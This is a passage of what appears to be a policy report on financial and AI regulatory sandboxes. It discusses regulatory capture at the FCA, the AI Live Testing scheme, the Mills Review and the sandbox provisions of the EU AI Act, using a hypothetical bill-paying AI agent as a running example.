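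The regulator also gains a stake in the firm's success. By admitting a firm, the FCA signals that it considers the product innovative and potentially good for consumers, so a failure would embarrass the regulator as well as the firm. Allen follows Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, in calling the regulator a "cheerleader" for the firms it admits. In *Regulators Nurturing FinTech Innovation* (2019), Ahern warns that pressure to produce successes may influence how regulators use their discretion. The FCA has a lot of discretion in its sandbox because it sets most customer protections case by case, so an officer could be lenient with a favoured firm without breaking any rule.

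In *Regulatory Lag, Regulatory Friction and Regulatory Transition as FinTech Disenablers* (2021), Ahern praises sandboxes as an inventive way to handle products that existing law did not anticipate. But she worries that regulators want their sandboxes to look successful, and that the easiest successes to display are firms that launch and grow.

Some regulators must promote innovation or growth as well as protect the public. The Ontario Securities Commission has an explicit duty to facilitate innovation. The FCA must promote competition and protect consumers, and the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave it a secondary objective of supporting economic growth and international competitiveness. Allen considers innovation mandates misguided, because people disagree so much about what counts as innovative that firms can use the word to attack protective rules. She cites Sarro's observation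 that Canadian regulators could have shut crypto platforms out of the country but might have looked hostile to innovation if they had.

Regulators can feel this pressure even without a formal duty, because countries compete for firms. Dardykina notes in *Is There Enough Sand in the Sandbox?* (2025) that governments may set up sandboxes mainly to attract fintech companies, and then focus less on whether the schemes work. Ahern finds that some Asian regulators have made speed a selling point. Malaysia's central bank promises a decision within 15 working days, and Singapore offers a 21-day route for certain kinds of business, while the FCA's panel takes eight to twelve weeks. Ahern worries that the short deadlines leave too little time to check whether applicants are fit to run a test.

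Most of these pressures exist outside sandboxes too, because ordinary supervisors also depend on banks for information and struggle with complicated products. Allen accepts that cognitive capture is a permanent risk and argues that sandboxes intensify it. Her argument is strongest on the regulator's stake in a firm's success, because supervisors have more to lose by criticising a start-up they selected from the applicants than a bank they were assigned.

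### Does a sandbox make products look safer than they are?

Brown and Piroska (2021) argue in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance* that the FCA's sandbox engages in "riskwashing". As with greenwashing, the regulator makes a company's product seem less risky through a superficial or narrow imitation of a real risk assessment. Their claim goes beyond the certification effect, in which outsiders read admission to the sandbox as approval, because it implies that the approval is also unjustified.

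Critics fault the design of sandboxes. A test with a few carefully selected customers cannot show how a product would affect the financial system. For example, 500 households could use a bill-paying agent without trouble, but a million agents moving savings out of the same bank on the same morning could cause a crisis. The firm and the regulator also talk in private, so they can easily control what outsiders learn about the risks. And because sandbox staff help shape the product, they are not independent when they evaluate it. An officer who suggested a £300 limit on payments would later have to judge whether £300 was low enough.

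Their remedy is to give more bodies the power to block a product. They object that financial experts at the FCA designed the sandbox, while consumer groups and other outsiders could comment only by invitation and at particular times.

The argument about independence is persuasive, but Brown and Piroska had little evidence of how FCA staff assess risk. The sandbox team refused to answer their detailed questions and referred them to the FCA's website, so Brown and Piroska relied on published documents and secondary sources. The refusal supports their complaint about secrecy but does not show that the assessments were superficial. Brown and Piroska also overstate how much the FCA relaxes its rules. They write that it can exempt firms from needing a financial services licence, but a firm that does regulated business in a test still needs one.

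The point about the financial system applies to any small trial. A trial of a new antibiotic in 500 people cannot show what will happen if bacteria become resistant to it, but it can show whether the drug makes patients ill. A small trial becomes misleading when someone presents it as evidence about a larger question.

### What firms said about the FCA

Lauren Fahy came closer to seeing the sandbox at work. For *Regulator reputation and the successful governance of innovation* (2022), a doctoral dissertation at Utrecht University, Fahy analysed the FCA's publications about the sandbox and interviewed 21 small or medium-sized fintech firms, 15 of which had taken part in it. Thirty-two firms, including some of those interviewed, answered Fahy's questionnaire.

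One participant said that the FCA did not "tend to accept compromises" on its rules, and another said that trying to change them was futile. Several thought that the sandbox was no faster or easier than ordinary authorisation. Some complained that the FCA expected them to follow practices that suited established companies, such as giving customers paper documents, which got in the way of fully digital products. Fahy suggests that this looks more like capture by the established companies than by the newcomers.

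Firms also trusted the FCA's innovation staff more than its other staff, especially enforcement officers, whom they considered much less open to new technology. Some firms were nervous about returning to the FCA to discuss new products after leaving the sandbox. This is mildly reassuring for the public, because it suggests that even if the innovation staff had become too sympathetic to firms, the enforcement officers had not.

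Other findings fit the critics' account better. The FCA often sets broad principles and leaves firms to work out how to meet them. In the sandbox, a firm proposes how its product will comply, and staff respond with general guidance and informal hints but rarely give definite answers. The seller of the bill-paying agent might propose that a weekly summary of payments is enough to keep customers informed. If the case officer doesn't object, the firm has in effect written its own standard. Fahy warns that this can weaken protection for the public, and cites researchers who partly blame a similar approach for the 2008 financial crisis.

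Fahy also found behaviour that resembles cheerleading. FCA staff introduced firms to possible partners and assured those partners that the regulator considered the test acceptable. One firm took a hesitant insurer to meet the FCA, and the insurer then agreed to go ahead. Another said it gained credibility with banks after the FCA began recommending that they talk to it. According to Fahy, the FCA deliberately reduced the perception of risk to promote innovation.

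This help can be legitimate. A bank may refuse to work with a start-up because it wrongly believes the product is illegal, and only the regulator can settle the matter. But a legal product can still be unsafe. Some firms gained credibility from being accepted into a sandbox, before they had tested anything. Others learned to describe their products in terms that regulators and investors found less alarming, which might reflect a better understanding of the risks or only better salesmanship.

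Fahy reaches no verdict on riskwashing. Most firms found the process demanding, and Fahy saw no sign that the FCA assessed risk more superficially in the sandbox than in its other authorisation procedures. But firms' accounts are imperfect evidence about capture. A firm that talked its case officer into a weak safeguard may believe the safeguard was proportionate, and a firm may call the FCA strict only because it wanted more than it got. Interviews with customers who took part in the tests and with case officers would help show whether capture occurred.

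### Did regulators change their rules?

CGAP's *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?* reports early results from its survey with the World Bank. Of the 28 regulators that had replied, 80% said that learning about new products was a main motive for launching a sandbox. Half said they had changed their rules in connection with sandbox tests and similar initiatives, in areas such as crowdfunding, cloud computing, electronic money and biometric identity checks for customers.

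That would be about 14 regulators, but the result is hard to interpret because "similar initiatives" could include advice services, and five of the 28 had no sandbox. Regulators also have a reason to say that their own schemes were useful. CGAP examined public information about nearly 100 firms in 12 sandboxes and found little evidence that the sandboxes had led to formal rule changes. It added that the effects might take longer to appear, or might be informal, as when a regulator reconsiders how it interprets an existing rule.

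Ahern reports that Denmark's financial regulator used what it learned in its sandbox to write recommendations in 2019 on how financial institutions should use machine learning. In the UK, several firms Fahy interviewed said their tests had informed the FCA's position on particular technologies. Christopher Woolard, then a senior FCA executive, said in 2018 that earlier experiments had "proved invaluable" when the FCA helped develop a common framework for cryptoassets.

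These regulators probably did learn something, though from very few firms. Denmark's sandbox takes no more than five at a time, and the firms that apply to any sandbox are an unusual group. Fahy adds that the FCA's tests are not scientific experiments on its rules. A regulator could test a rule by applying it to some firms and not others, then comparing the results, but the FCA never said it intended to do this. Its staff may still come to treat one firm's experience as a proper trial.

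A changed rule doesn't necessarily show that a regulator has learned something either. Suppose the FCA requires customers to confirm any payment above £300 made by an AI agent, and raises the limit to £500 after a test. If the payment records showed that customers confirmed almost every request and that fraud was no more common between £300 and £500 than below £300, the FCA learned something. If it raised the limit because the firm complained that confirmations annoyed customers, it may have been captured. The new rule would be the same in both cases, so an outsider would need to see the evidence behind it to tell which had happened.

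### Signs that could tell capture from learning

A captured regulator and a well-informed one can look very similar. Both know more about the technology than before and speak well of it, and both may relax their rules. The most useful evidence for telling them apart would be decisions that hurt a firm the regulator had chosen to help.

| Possible sign | What is on record |
|---|---|
| The regulator refuses applicants | The FCA accepted 14 firms in 2025/26 and received 142 applications, but the main reasons for refusal were not about safety |
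| The regulator stops a test | In 2017 the FCA reported one early closure, which was for lack of customers |
| The regulator tightens its rules after a test | Canadian regulators did so in 2023, but only after major crypto platforms had failed |
| Staff leave to work for sandbox firms | The FCA does not appear to have published figures |
| The regulator publishes findings against a firm's wishes | The CFPB criticised Payactiv by name, while the FCA normally keeps firms' proposals confidential |

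Refusals are weak evidence against capture because they come before the regulator has any stake in the firm's success. An FCA official who turns down a familiar budgeting app gives up nothing. Stopping a test is much harder because it means admitting that the regulator picked the wrong firm or agreed to inadequate safeguards.

A long record without stopped tests would be worth investigating. If each test had a one-in-twenty chance of going badly enough to justify stopping it, the chance of seeing no such test in 100 would be less than 1%. The FCA has admitted more than 100 firms and does not appear to have published a case of stopping a test to protect customers. It may have stopped some privately, or chosen firms so carefully that serious problems were much rarer than one in twenty. Staff may also have been reluctant to act. Knowing how many tests the FCA stopped, and why, would help distinguish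 these explanations.

Staff moves from regulators to fintech firms are ambiguous evidence of capture. An officer who hopes for a job at a firm may treat it gently, but firms also have good reasons to hire people who understand the rules. Officers regularly joining firms whose tests they had supervised would be more worrying than officers moving to the industry in general.

The CFPB's criticism of Payactiv is the clearest case of a regulator publicly faulting a company to which it had given special treatment. But the CFPB had a new director by then, so the officials in charge had little of their own reputation at stake in the approval. Regulators may be willing to do this only after a change of leadership.

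The FCA's record is weakest on publication. Fahy found that firms whose tests fail have no obligation to explain publicly what went wrong. The FCA and the firm may learn from the failure, but other firms can repeat the mistake, and outsiders cannot check whether the regulator responded properly. Several firms wanted more openness and suggested a network where former participants could share what they had learned.

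### What the learning costs

Sandboxes are expensive because staff have to work with firms one at a time. The main international evidence is *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations To Enable Inclusive FinTech* (2019), by CCAF and the office of the UN Secretary-General's special advocate for inclusive finance (UNSGSA). The research included interviews with more than 40 regulators in over 20 jurisdictions.

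The study found that almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources needed. It also concluded that regulators could settle most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without a live test, and that innovation hubs and other tools might achieve similar results more cheaply. Allen goes further, arguing that if firms benefit mainly from the regulator's guidance, much of the regulator's own learning probably happens while it gives that guidance, which it can do without loosening any rules.

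Fahy's interviews partly support her. Firms and the FCA discussed how the law applied to a product almost entirely before the test, while the firm was applying, seeking authorisation or negotiating its test plan. They were supposed to have resolved the legal questions by the time customers used the product.

Hubs also reach more firms. In CGAP's sample, innovation hubs had accepted 170 applications on average, while sandboxes had accepted 13. Dardykina cites figures from the European financial supervisors showing that the EU had 41 hubs and 14 sandboxes by October 2023. These counts do not measure how much a regulator learns from each firm, and advising 170 firms for an hour each may teach it less than spending six months with 13.

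The comparison also depends on what the regulator wants to know. By studying the law and the firm's business model, staff at a hub can work out whether the bill-paying agent needs a licence, but not how often it pays forged invoices. Most of the questions that fintech firms brought to regulators were apparently like the one about licensing. With AI agents, a larger share may be about how the product behaves, which would strengthen the case for some form of testing, though not necessarily on real customers.

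A regulator that tries to run a sandbox cheaply may also become easier to capture, because staff with little time or experience have to rely more on what firms tell them. Some firms told Fahy that experienced, fairly senior officers had handled the early cohorts, while later ones had more junior staff who knew less law and had less authority to make decisions. Some of this was second-hand, heard from others in the industry. If these accounts are accurate, the FCA's growing experience of sandboxes did not always reach the staff who dealt with firms.

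Sharing the work between countries could reduce the cost, but the one large attempt went badly. The Global Financial Innovation Network's cross-border trial produced only two live tests from 38 applications, and Allen reports that no second round followed. She suspects that regulators who want their own firms to succeed will be reluctant to share what they know with regulators testing other firms. The trial isn't proof of this, since the need to meet each country's entry criteria could explain the low numbers. Without a working joint scheme, a company that sold its AI agent in five countries might go through five separate tests, and if one regulator found a fault, the other four might not learn of it.

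## How are financial regulators testing AI agents now?

The FCA runs a separate scheme, AI Live Testing, for AI products that are nearly ready to launch. Firms use these products with real customers while FCA staff and a specialist company, Advai, advise on what to test and monitor. This partly addresses Allen's worry that regulators lack the technical expertise to question what firms tell them. Some firms are testing agentic payments, in which an AI agent makes payments for someone. This makes the scheme the FCA's closest to a supervised test of the bill-paying agent. The FCA plans to publish an evaluation of the results in the first quarter of 2027.

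### Who takes part

Under the FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, an applicant must sell financial products or supply AI models that matter to financial services. It needs a well-developed prototype, some test results and a plan to launch within a few months, and it must have identified the risks specific to its product. The product should support the FCA's objectives and have the potential to help the UK economy grow. An FCA panel chooses the firms, aiming for a mix of large and small ones, and considers how innovative each product is.

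The main difference from the Regulatory Sandbox is that the FCA expects firms in AI Live Testing to have any licence they need already, whereas a start-up can join the Regulatory Sandbox to get a restricted one. This expectation favours established firms, and many of the participants in AI Live Testing are banks or other large companies.

| | First cohort (from October 2025) | Second cohort (from April 2026) |
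|---|---|---|
| Firms | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group (Scottish Widows), Palindrome, UBS |
| Uses the FCA has mentioned | Debt resolution, financial advice, complaints handling, help with spending and saving | Investment support, credit score insights, agentic payments, money-laundering detection, identity checks on customers |

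Scottish Widows is in both groups, so 14 firms fill the 15 places. The FCA did not say which firm is testing which product. GoCardless collects bank payments for businesses, so a reasonable guess is that it is testing agentic payments. It is also unclear whether the agents in these tests make payments without a person's approval.

The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that British banks are ahead of their European rivals in trying out AI agents for customers, partly because of the FCA's testing schemes. If so, AI Live Testing may already affect which products banks develop, before anyone knows how well the tests work.

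### How a test works

A test has three phases. In the first, discovery, the firm explains what its AI system is for, how it works and who oversees it. The firm and the FCA then agree on the main risks. For a debt-advice tool, these might include recommending a repayment plan that the customer cannot afford.

In the second phase, framework validation, FCA staff and Advai examine how the firm plans to test and monitor the system, and judge how well that would address the agreed risks. If the firm planned to measure only customer satisfaction, for instance, they could point out that a customer may be happy with an unaffordable payment plan until the first missed payment.

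In the third phase, the firm puts the system into use and monitors it against the agreed risks and measures. The firm carries out the test itself and assesses the findings with Advai and the FCA. The FCA may ask to see the monitoring data. Each cohort runs for about six months, though the length of a test depends on the product.

In *AI Live Testing*, Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's advanced analytics unit, explains that the FCA looks at the whole system, including the model, the setting in which the firm uses it, human oversight, and controls on inputs and outputs. Towers argues that risks can be understood only in the context of a particular use. This approach is sensible for AI agents because a £300 payment limit could make an unreliable model much less dangerous, and careless access controls could let a criminal misuse an excellent one.

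These tests have no common set of measurements. The FCA's *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025) describes a hypothetical lender that uses AI to decide who gets credit. The lender might track approval rates, interest rates and loan terms for different groups of people, and default rates in good and bad economic times. It could also limit the number of loans during the test, have staff review decisions and set up a "stop button" procedure. Choosing measures for each product suits the product but makes results hard to compare. If two firms tested bill-paying agents and only one counted late payments as errors, a difference in their error rates might only reflect that choice.

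### Advai's role

Everything a firm gives the FCA for AI Live Testing also goes to Advai, a British company that specialises in testing AI systems, so the firm has to explain its system to people who know how such systems fail. Advai's staff have signed confidentiality agreements and work on FCA laptops.

The firm still runs the test and collects the data, so Advai's involvement does not make the results independent assurance. Suppose a firm reports ten errors in 10,000 payments. Advai can question how the firm counted them, but the terms do not require the much stronger check of drawing its own sample of payments and comparing them with the original bills.

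Advai also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it sells AI testing and assurance and could benefit if the FCA came to expect the kind of tests it offers. It describes its role as including "collaboratively defining what 'good'" AI looks like in practice (Advai, 2025). Such conflicts of interest are common with outside experts, since the people who know how to test AI systems often do it for a living. The FCA could reduce the problem by publishing the methods it used, so that other testing companies could criticise or copy them.

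### What the FCA does not approve

Under its terms, AI Live Testing is exploratory and does not cover auditing or technical certification, so completing a test doesn't mean the FCA has found a product safe. Firms remain responsible for following the rules.

The FCA may give participants individual guidance, or waive or modify a rule where appropriate, but joining does not in itself suspend any rule. The FCA does not appear to have said publicly whether any of the 14 firms received a waiver, so it is unclear whether customers in these tests have less protection than usual.

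The FCA can also suspend or end a firm's participation at any time, but this power is limited. A bank that leaves AI Live Testing keeps its full licence and could continue using its AI system unless the FCA used its ordinary powers to stop it. Like Upstart, a participant could leave if its regulator asked for too much.

A firm might still advertise its participation as approval, as Payactiv did with its sandbox order in the United States. The FCA makes this easier by announcing participants' names and describing the scheme as helping to ensure that AI is "deployed safely and responsibly". A reader could easily miss that the FCA does not certify the products.

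### What the evaluation might measure

The FCA has postponed its evaluation of the scheme twice, from spring 2026 to late 2026 and then to early 2027. It extended the pilot because testing can take months. The longer pilot may produce better evidence, but firms and other regulators are already making decisions about AI agents without it.

In its 2025 proposal, the FCA said it might judge success by how many firms applied and successfully tested their models, the types of models and their uses, the effect on the market, and evidence of good outcomes for consumers. The list did not include complaints, financial losses or tests stopped for safety reasons. An evaluation based only on the listed measures could look favourable even if some customers lost money. The list was provisional, so the FCA can still add measures of harm.

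Industry feedback will partly determine whether the scheme becomes permanent. The FCA should also seek feedback from customers who used the products, especially those who had problems.

### The Supercharged Sandbox is a different kind of test

The FCA's Supercharged Sandbox is separate from AI Live Testing and has no live customers. Firms use it to develop AI products with synthetic data, powerful computers and technical support. According to the FCA, it received 132 applications and supported 23 firms in its first year.

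| | AI Live Testing | Supercharged Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of product | Nearly ready to launch | Early development |
| Who uses it | Real customers | The firm's own developers |
| Main support | Advice on rules, risks and monitoring | Computing power, data and software |
| Firms | 14 in two cohorts | 23 in the first cohort |
| What a good result could show | The product worked for these customers during the test | The product worked on the data and tasks provided |

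The two figures add up to 37 firms, but the FCA has not tested all of those firms' AI products on the public. A bill-paying agent might handle all its synthetic invoices correctly because they are neat and follow the formats its developers expected, but fail when real customers forward blurry photographs, dispute bills or change banks halfway through the month.

But artificial data is better for some purposes. A developer could give the agent 10,000 forged invoices and count how many it paid, without anyone losing money. A live test might include only a few forged invoices, and deliberately sending more to customers would be hard to justify. The two sets of results would be useful together, provided that the FCA reported them separately.

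### What firms wanted from live testing

The FCA asked for comments before it opened the scheme and received 67 responses, only 15 of them from regulated firms. The rest came from organisations such as AI companies, consultancies, universities and trade associations, some of which could expect to sell testing services or take part. Advai, NatWest and Palindrome all responded and later had roles in the scheme. The responses are therefore better evidence of what the industry wanted than of what customers needed.

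The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports broad support for the proposal. Many firms said that uncertainty about the rules or a lack of skilled staff had kept their working AI prototypes from reaching customers. A few said that senior managers hesitated because they could be held personally accountable and did not know what counted as taking "reasonable steps" to prevent harm.

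Respondents disagreed about whether anyone can test advanced AI models adequately. Almost all pointed out that AI systems can give different answers to the same question, and some asked how accurate a system must be before it is ready, such as whether 90% is enough or it should be 95%. For the bill-paying agent, even 95% would be far too low, because a household with ten bills a month would see a mistake about every two months. Someone who pays the same bills by hand and forgets one a year gets more than 99% right.

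A small number raised a problem particularly relevant to agents. Firms often test AI models separately but then connect them, so that one model's output becomes another's instruction. Suppose one agent reads invoices and another sends payments. The first might correctly report the new account number on a fraudulent invoice, and the second might correctly pay that account. Each would pass its own test, but together they would send the customer's money to a fraudster, so the whole chain needs testing.

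Respondents also noted that suppliers continuously update large AI models in ways users cannot see, so a bank may not know when its own product has changed.

Some of the requests would improve the evidence, but others would make it worse. A few firms wanted a safe harbour, with proportionate leniency from the FCA for firms that disclosed failures. Others suggested that firms send anonymised performance data to a central store of AI incidents. Both ideas could help firms avoid repeating a competitor's mistake. The FCA was also repeatedly asked to publicise success stories, but publishing only these would make AI products look safer than they are.

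Respondents also wanted AI Live Testing kept separate from ordinary supervision. Firms would probably speak more openly if they did not fear punishment, but the separation would be harmful if it stopped the FCA's supervisors from learning about a dangerous fault. Some respondents thought the scheme could help the market tell responsible uses of AI from riskier ones, which is close to asking for the certification that the FCA says it does not provide.

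### The Mills Review and the FCA's new guidance

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), the FCA's review of AI in retail finance, suggests that schemes like AI Live Testing will need to do more. It describes five roles a person can have as AI takes on more work: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver authorises each action the AI has prepared, while an observer sets limits and watches the results. The bill-paying agent's customer is an observer, so the agent needs testing without a person approving each payment.

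Mills makes seven recommendations to the FCA's board. Three would directly affect the testing and supervision of agents:

- The FCA should expand its AI Lab, which includes AI Live Testing, so that it can assess AI models and systems and form its own understanding of them.
- Firms should keep testing AI systems after launch, because a check at one moment can miss later changes in behaviour.
- The FCA should use AI to look for problems across many firms at once.

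The third recommendation deals with a risk that no single firm could see in its own test. If many banks rely on the same AI model, one bad update could cause all their agents to make the same mistake. Mills also considers how the pricing of savings and insurance could change if large numbers of agents continuously moved customers' money in search of better deals.

The review also recommends building the foundations for agentic finance. According to Addleshaw Goddard, it calls for a way to verify an agent's identity and to let customers give the agent limited authority that they can revoke. The UK does not yet define an agent's identity. Without an agreed way to verify it, a bank may be unable to tell a customer's bill-paying agent from a criminal's software posing as one.

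In October 2026 the FCA published its promised report on good and poor practice, *AI in financial services* (2026). The report draws on AI Live Testing, the Supercharged Sandbox, ordinary supervision and conversations with industry. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) says it concentrates on how firms treat customers, governance and accountability, and keeping services running when something fails. The FCA also warns firms against relying too heavily on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026).

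The guidance is useful to firms, but it combines lessons from several kinds of work, so it is not an evaluation of AI Live Testing. It may also lead to stricter supervision. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA has found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies, and that lawyers expect it to take action. The 14 firms in AI Live Testing are a small, carefully chosen group, so good results from them would be weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

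### Hong Kong, Singapore and the United States

In 2025 the FCA said it did not believe anyone else offered a service like AI Live Testing. Hong Kong's banking regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, had opened a related scheme, the GenA.I. Sandbox, in 2024. Banks use computers at Cyberport, a government-owned technology centre, to try out generative AI with technical help and feedback from supervisors. They already have licences, so the main attraction is the help and feedback. The original design is closer to the Supercharged Sandbox than to a supervised launch because it emphasises computing facilities.

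Singapore's AI Verify is a testing framework with software tools that firms can use to run standard technical tests. It is based on principles from the government's media and technology agency, not its financial regulator. Running the tools doesn't involve customers or exempt firms from any rules. Some respondents to the FCA's consultation suggested linking AI Live Testing to AI Verify. This could spare a company that sells its agent in several countries from repeating the same technical tests in each. Each regulator would still have to check how the agent worked with local banks and laws.

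A US bill, the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, would relax rules more directly. As introduced in Congress in 2025, it would have federal financial regulators set up labs for AI projects. A firm could ask a regulator to waive or change particular rules, and would propose another way to meet the rules' aims. If the regulator agreed, the firm would follow that plan during its project, which could involve ordinary customers.

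Suppose a rule required customers to confirm every payment. The firm selling the bill-paying agent might propose sending a weekly summary and refunding any mistakes instead. This would protect customers equally well only if they noticed errors quickly enough and the firm could afford the refunds. The regulator would need to check both, because the firm would have written the proposal to suit its own product.

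### Putting the bill-paying agent through AI Live Testing

Suppose the start-up that sells the bill-paying agent already has a licence, and the FCA admits it to AI Live Testing. In the discovery phase, the firm and the FCA agree that the main risks are forged invoices, misread bills and transfers that leave the current account short. The firm proposes to measure how many payments go through. During framework validation, Advai points out that a payment can go through and still be wrong, so the firm agrees to compare a sample of payments with the original bills. The agent then starts paying bills for 500 households.

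The test should give the firm and the FCA an estimate of how often the agent makes mistakes, though a sample of 500 households limits how confident they can be in it. The test could also show how serious the mistakes are, if the firm records the size of each loss and whether it recovered the money. The public might not see either result, since the FCA keeps firms' confidential information private and plans to report on the scheme as a whole.

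The FCA would probably also learn whether the firm can stop the agent. It could ask for a demonstration and for a plan to pay any rent due the next morning. The terms leave such details to each test, so what the FCA learns would depend on whether someone asks.

The test would not settle who pays for an agent's mistake. Under current payment rules, the customer's bank or other payment provider generally bears the loss from a payment the customer did not authorise. Pinsent Masons gives the example of a customer letting an agent spend £100 a month. The customer has approved the budget but none of the individual payments, so it is unclear which ones count as unauthorised. Payment Expert (2026) reports that the FCA will consider whether agentic payments need new or different rules.

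Albu reports that, under the FCA's November 2026 expectations, a regulated firm remains responsible for following the rules even if another company supplied its AI system. Banks are also supposed to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities they would take on. But a customer who has paid a forged invoice still can't tell from this whether to claim from the start-up or the bank.

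AI Live Testing goes further than the Regulatory Sandbox on changes to the product. The FCA admits a firm for one use of AI, and the firm must discuss any material change to that use with the FCA. If a bill-paying agent also began to arrange loans, the firm would clearly have to report it. It is less clear whether the firm would have to report a new underlying model, because the agent would still be paying bills and the firm might decide that its use had not changed.

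The terms also do not require a firm to repeat the test if its supplier replaces the model after the test ends. The FCA has said it will keep assessing agentic services and how they change, but to do that for the bill-paying agent, its supervisors would first have to find out that the supplier had replaced the model.

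## What do AI sandbox laws outside finance allow and require?

A bank that joins the FCA's AI Live Testing still has to follow every rule, unless the FCA separately waives one. Some governments have gone further and passed laws that relax rules for AI products in many industries. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have a sandbox, and Utah and Texas have created their own. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a US bill, and the UK government's AI Growth Lab are only proposals.

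| | EU AI Act | Utah | Texas | SANDBOX Act (bill) | AI Growth Lab (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the state relaxes | Fines under the AI Act | Enforcement of named state rules | Named state rules | Named federal regulations | Named regulations, within "red lines" |
| Who is liable for harm | The firm | The firm | The firm, under any law not waived | The firm, according to Cruz | Not settled |
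| Who tests | The firm, under a national authority | The firm, with state audits | The firm, with quarterly reports | The firm, which must report harm within 72 hours | The firm, under government or a regulator |
| What happens at exit | The firm gets a report it can use to show compliance | The firm reports any harm, and the rules apply again | The test ends after 36 months unless extended | The waiver ends after two years unless renewed, up to ten years | Successful rule changes could become permanent |
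| What is published | Annual reports, and exit reports by agreement | Agreements, some results and an annual report | An annual report to the legislature | Which firms take part, with reports to Congress | Not settled |

In the EU and Utah, the authorities promise not to punish a firm for certain breaches, but people harmed by its product can still sue. If a bill-paying agent paid a forged invoice, for example, its seller could avoid a fine but still have to compensate the customer.

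### Stated purposes

The FCA's original aims for its sandbox included helping firms raise money, but none of the three AI laws in force lists investment as a purpose. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Marcelin's research note for the European Parliament, lists the EU's aims as legal certainty, shared good practice, innovation and competitiveness, regulatory learning, and faster access to the EU market. Safety is not on that list, though the Act separately requires authorities to help firms identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

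Utah puts more emphasis on research. Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), its programme exists to study the risks and benefits of AI, evaluate regulation, recommend laws and encourage "responsible deployment". According to MultiState, the original wording was to "encourage the development" of AI, so the law now puts slightly more weight on safety. Texas names both safety and innovation.

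The two proposals are more openly about growth. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* presents Cruz's bill as part of a plan for American leadership in AI that would preserve accountability. In the UK, the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in June 2026 that the AI Growth Lab would increase growth, build trust and help reform regulation. DSIT's consultation document also advertised the doubtful figure of 6.6 times more investment. The government promises close supervision as a condition of the pilots, not as their purpose.

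### How an EU sandbox works

Article 57 of the AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one sandbox or join another country's. A firm and the national authority first agree on a sandbox plan that covers the test's aims, conditions, timetable and methods. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* compares this plan to a research protocol, because both commit people to their methods in advance. For the bill-paying agent, the plan might limit the test to 500 households and define what counts as a mistaken payment.

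A firm that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act for what it does in the sandbox. The protection covers other laws only if the authorities responsible for them helped supervise the test and gave guidance. A payments regulator that did not take part in the sandbox could therefore still fine the agent's seller. The authority can suspend or end a test if it finds a serious risk that the firm cannot reduce.

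The firm remains liable for any damage the test causes to other people. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* reports criticism that this liability could deter developers from joining. It may deter some, but otherwise the loss would fall on customers, who know much less about the product than the firm does.

When the test ends, the authority writes an exit report on what the firm did, the results and what both sides learned. The firm can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully. Assessors must take both documents "positively into account" in the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. They must also speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent, but can still find that the system fails.

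This gives an exit report more legal weight than the final report in an FCA test, though how much depends on the product. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging people's creditworthiness but not paying bills. The seller of a simple bill-paying agent would probably have no such assessment to speed up, and would benefit more from showing the report to investors.

The public may never see the exit report, because both the firm and the authority must agree to publish it. Authorities must publish annual reports or summaries of them, covering both incidents and good practice. These reports would be more useful than the FCA's application figures if they gave the number and severity of incidents in each kind of test.

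Article 58 leaves the detailed rules to the European Commission and makes the sandboxes free for small firms, apart from exceptional costs. The Commission's draft of December 2025 would admit only AI systems that are not yet on the market. An agent already on sale would have no obvious way to enter a sandbox, even if customers were reporting new faults.

Article 59 lets a firm reuse personal data collected for another purpose to develop an AI system that serves a substantial public interest in an area such as health or transport. The firm may do this only if anonymous or synthetic data would be inadequate, and it must delete the personal data afterwards. A developer could use old hospital scans to train a system that detects cancer, but a bill-paying agent would probably not qualify.

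### Testing on the public

An EU sandbox can include tests in real-world conditions, with safeguards agreed between the firm and the authority. Outside a sandbox, Article 60 lets firms test certain high-risk systems on people if they have an approved plan and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people involved. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more.

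Under Article 60, the firm must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. This is a sensible safeguard for software that ranks job applicants, because a person can reconsider a rejected application. The requirement would be much harder to meet for an agent that sends money to strangers. The EU has since amended the rules on real-world testing and access to sandboxes, effective 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

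### A later deadline and one confirmed sandbox

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of EU amendments, moved the deadline for member states to have their sandboxes running from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendments came into force on 27 July 2026. They also let the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, set up an EU-level sandbox, with priority for smaller companies, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

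Spain has the only national sandbox under the Act confirmed to be operating. Marcelin cites an August 2025 count by Deirdre Ahern, in which five other countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced plans. The Regulatory Review also lists only one operating sandbox for May 2026, but this figure may rest on the earlier count, and more could have opened since.

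Spain's sandbox began in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. By December the Spanish authority had used the experience to write guidelines on complying with the Act. The guidelines are reasonable evidence that the regulator learned from the sandbox, but not that the 12 systems were safe.

Marcelin also warns that some national authorities may have fewer resources than others and that firms may choose the least demanding sandbox. If assessors gave every exit report the same weight, a firm could benefit throughout the EU from picking a weak supervisor.

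### State sandboxes in Utah and Texas

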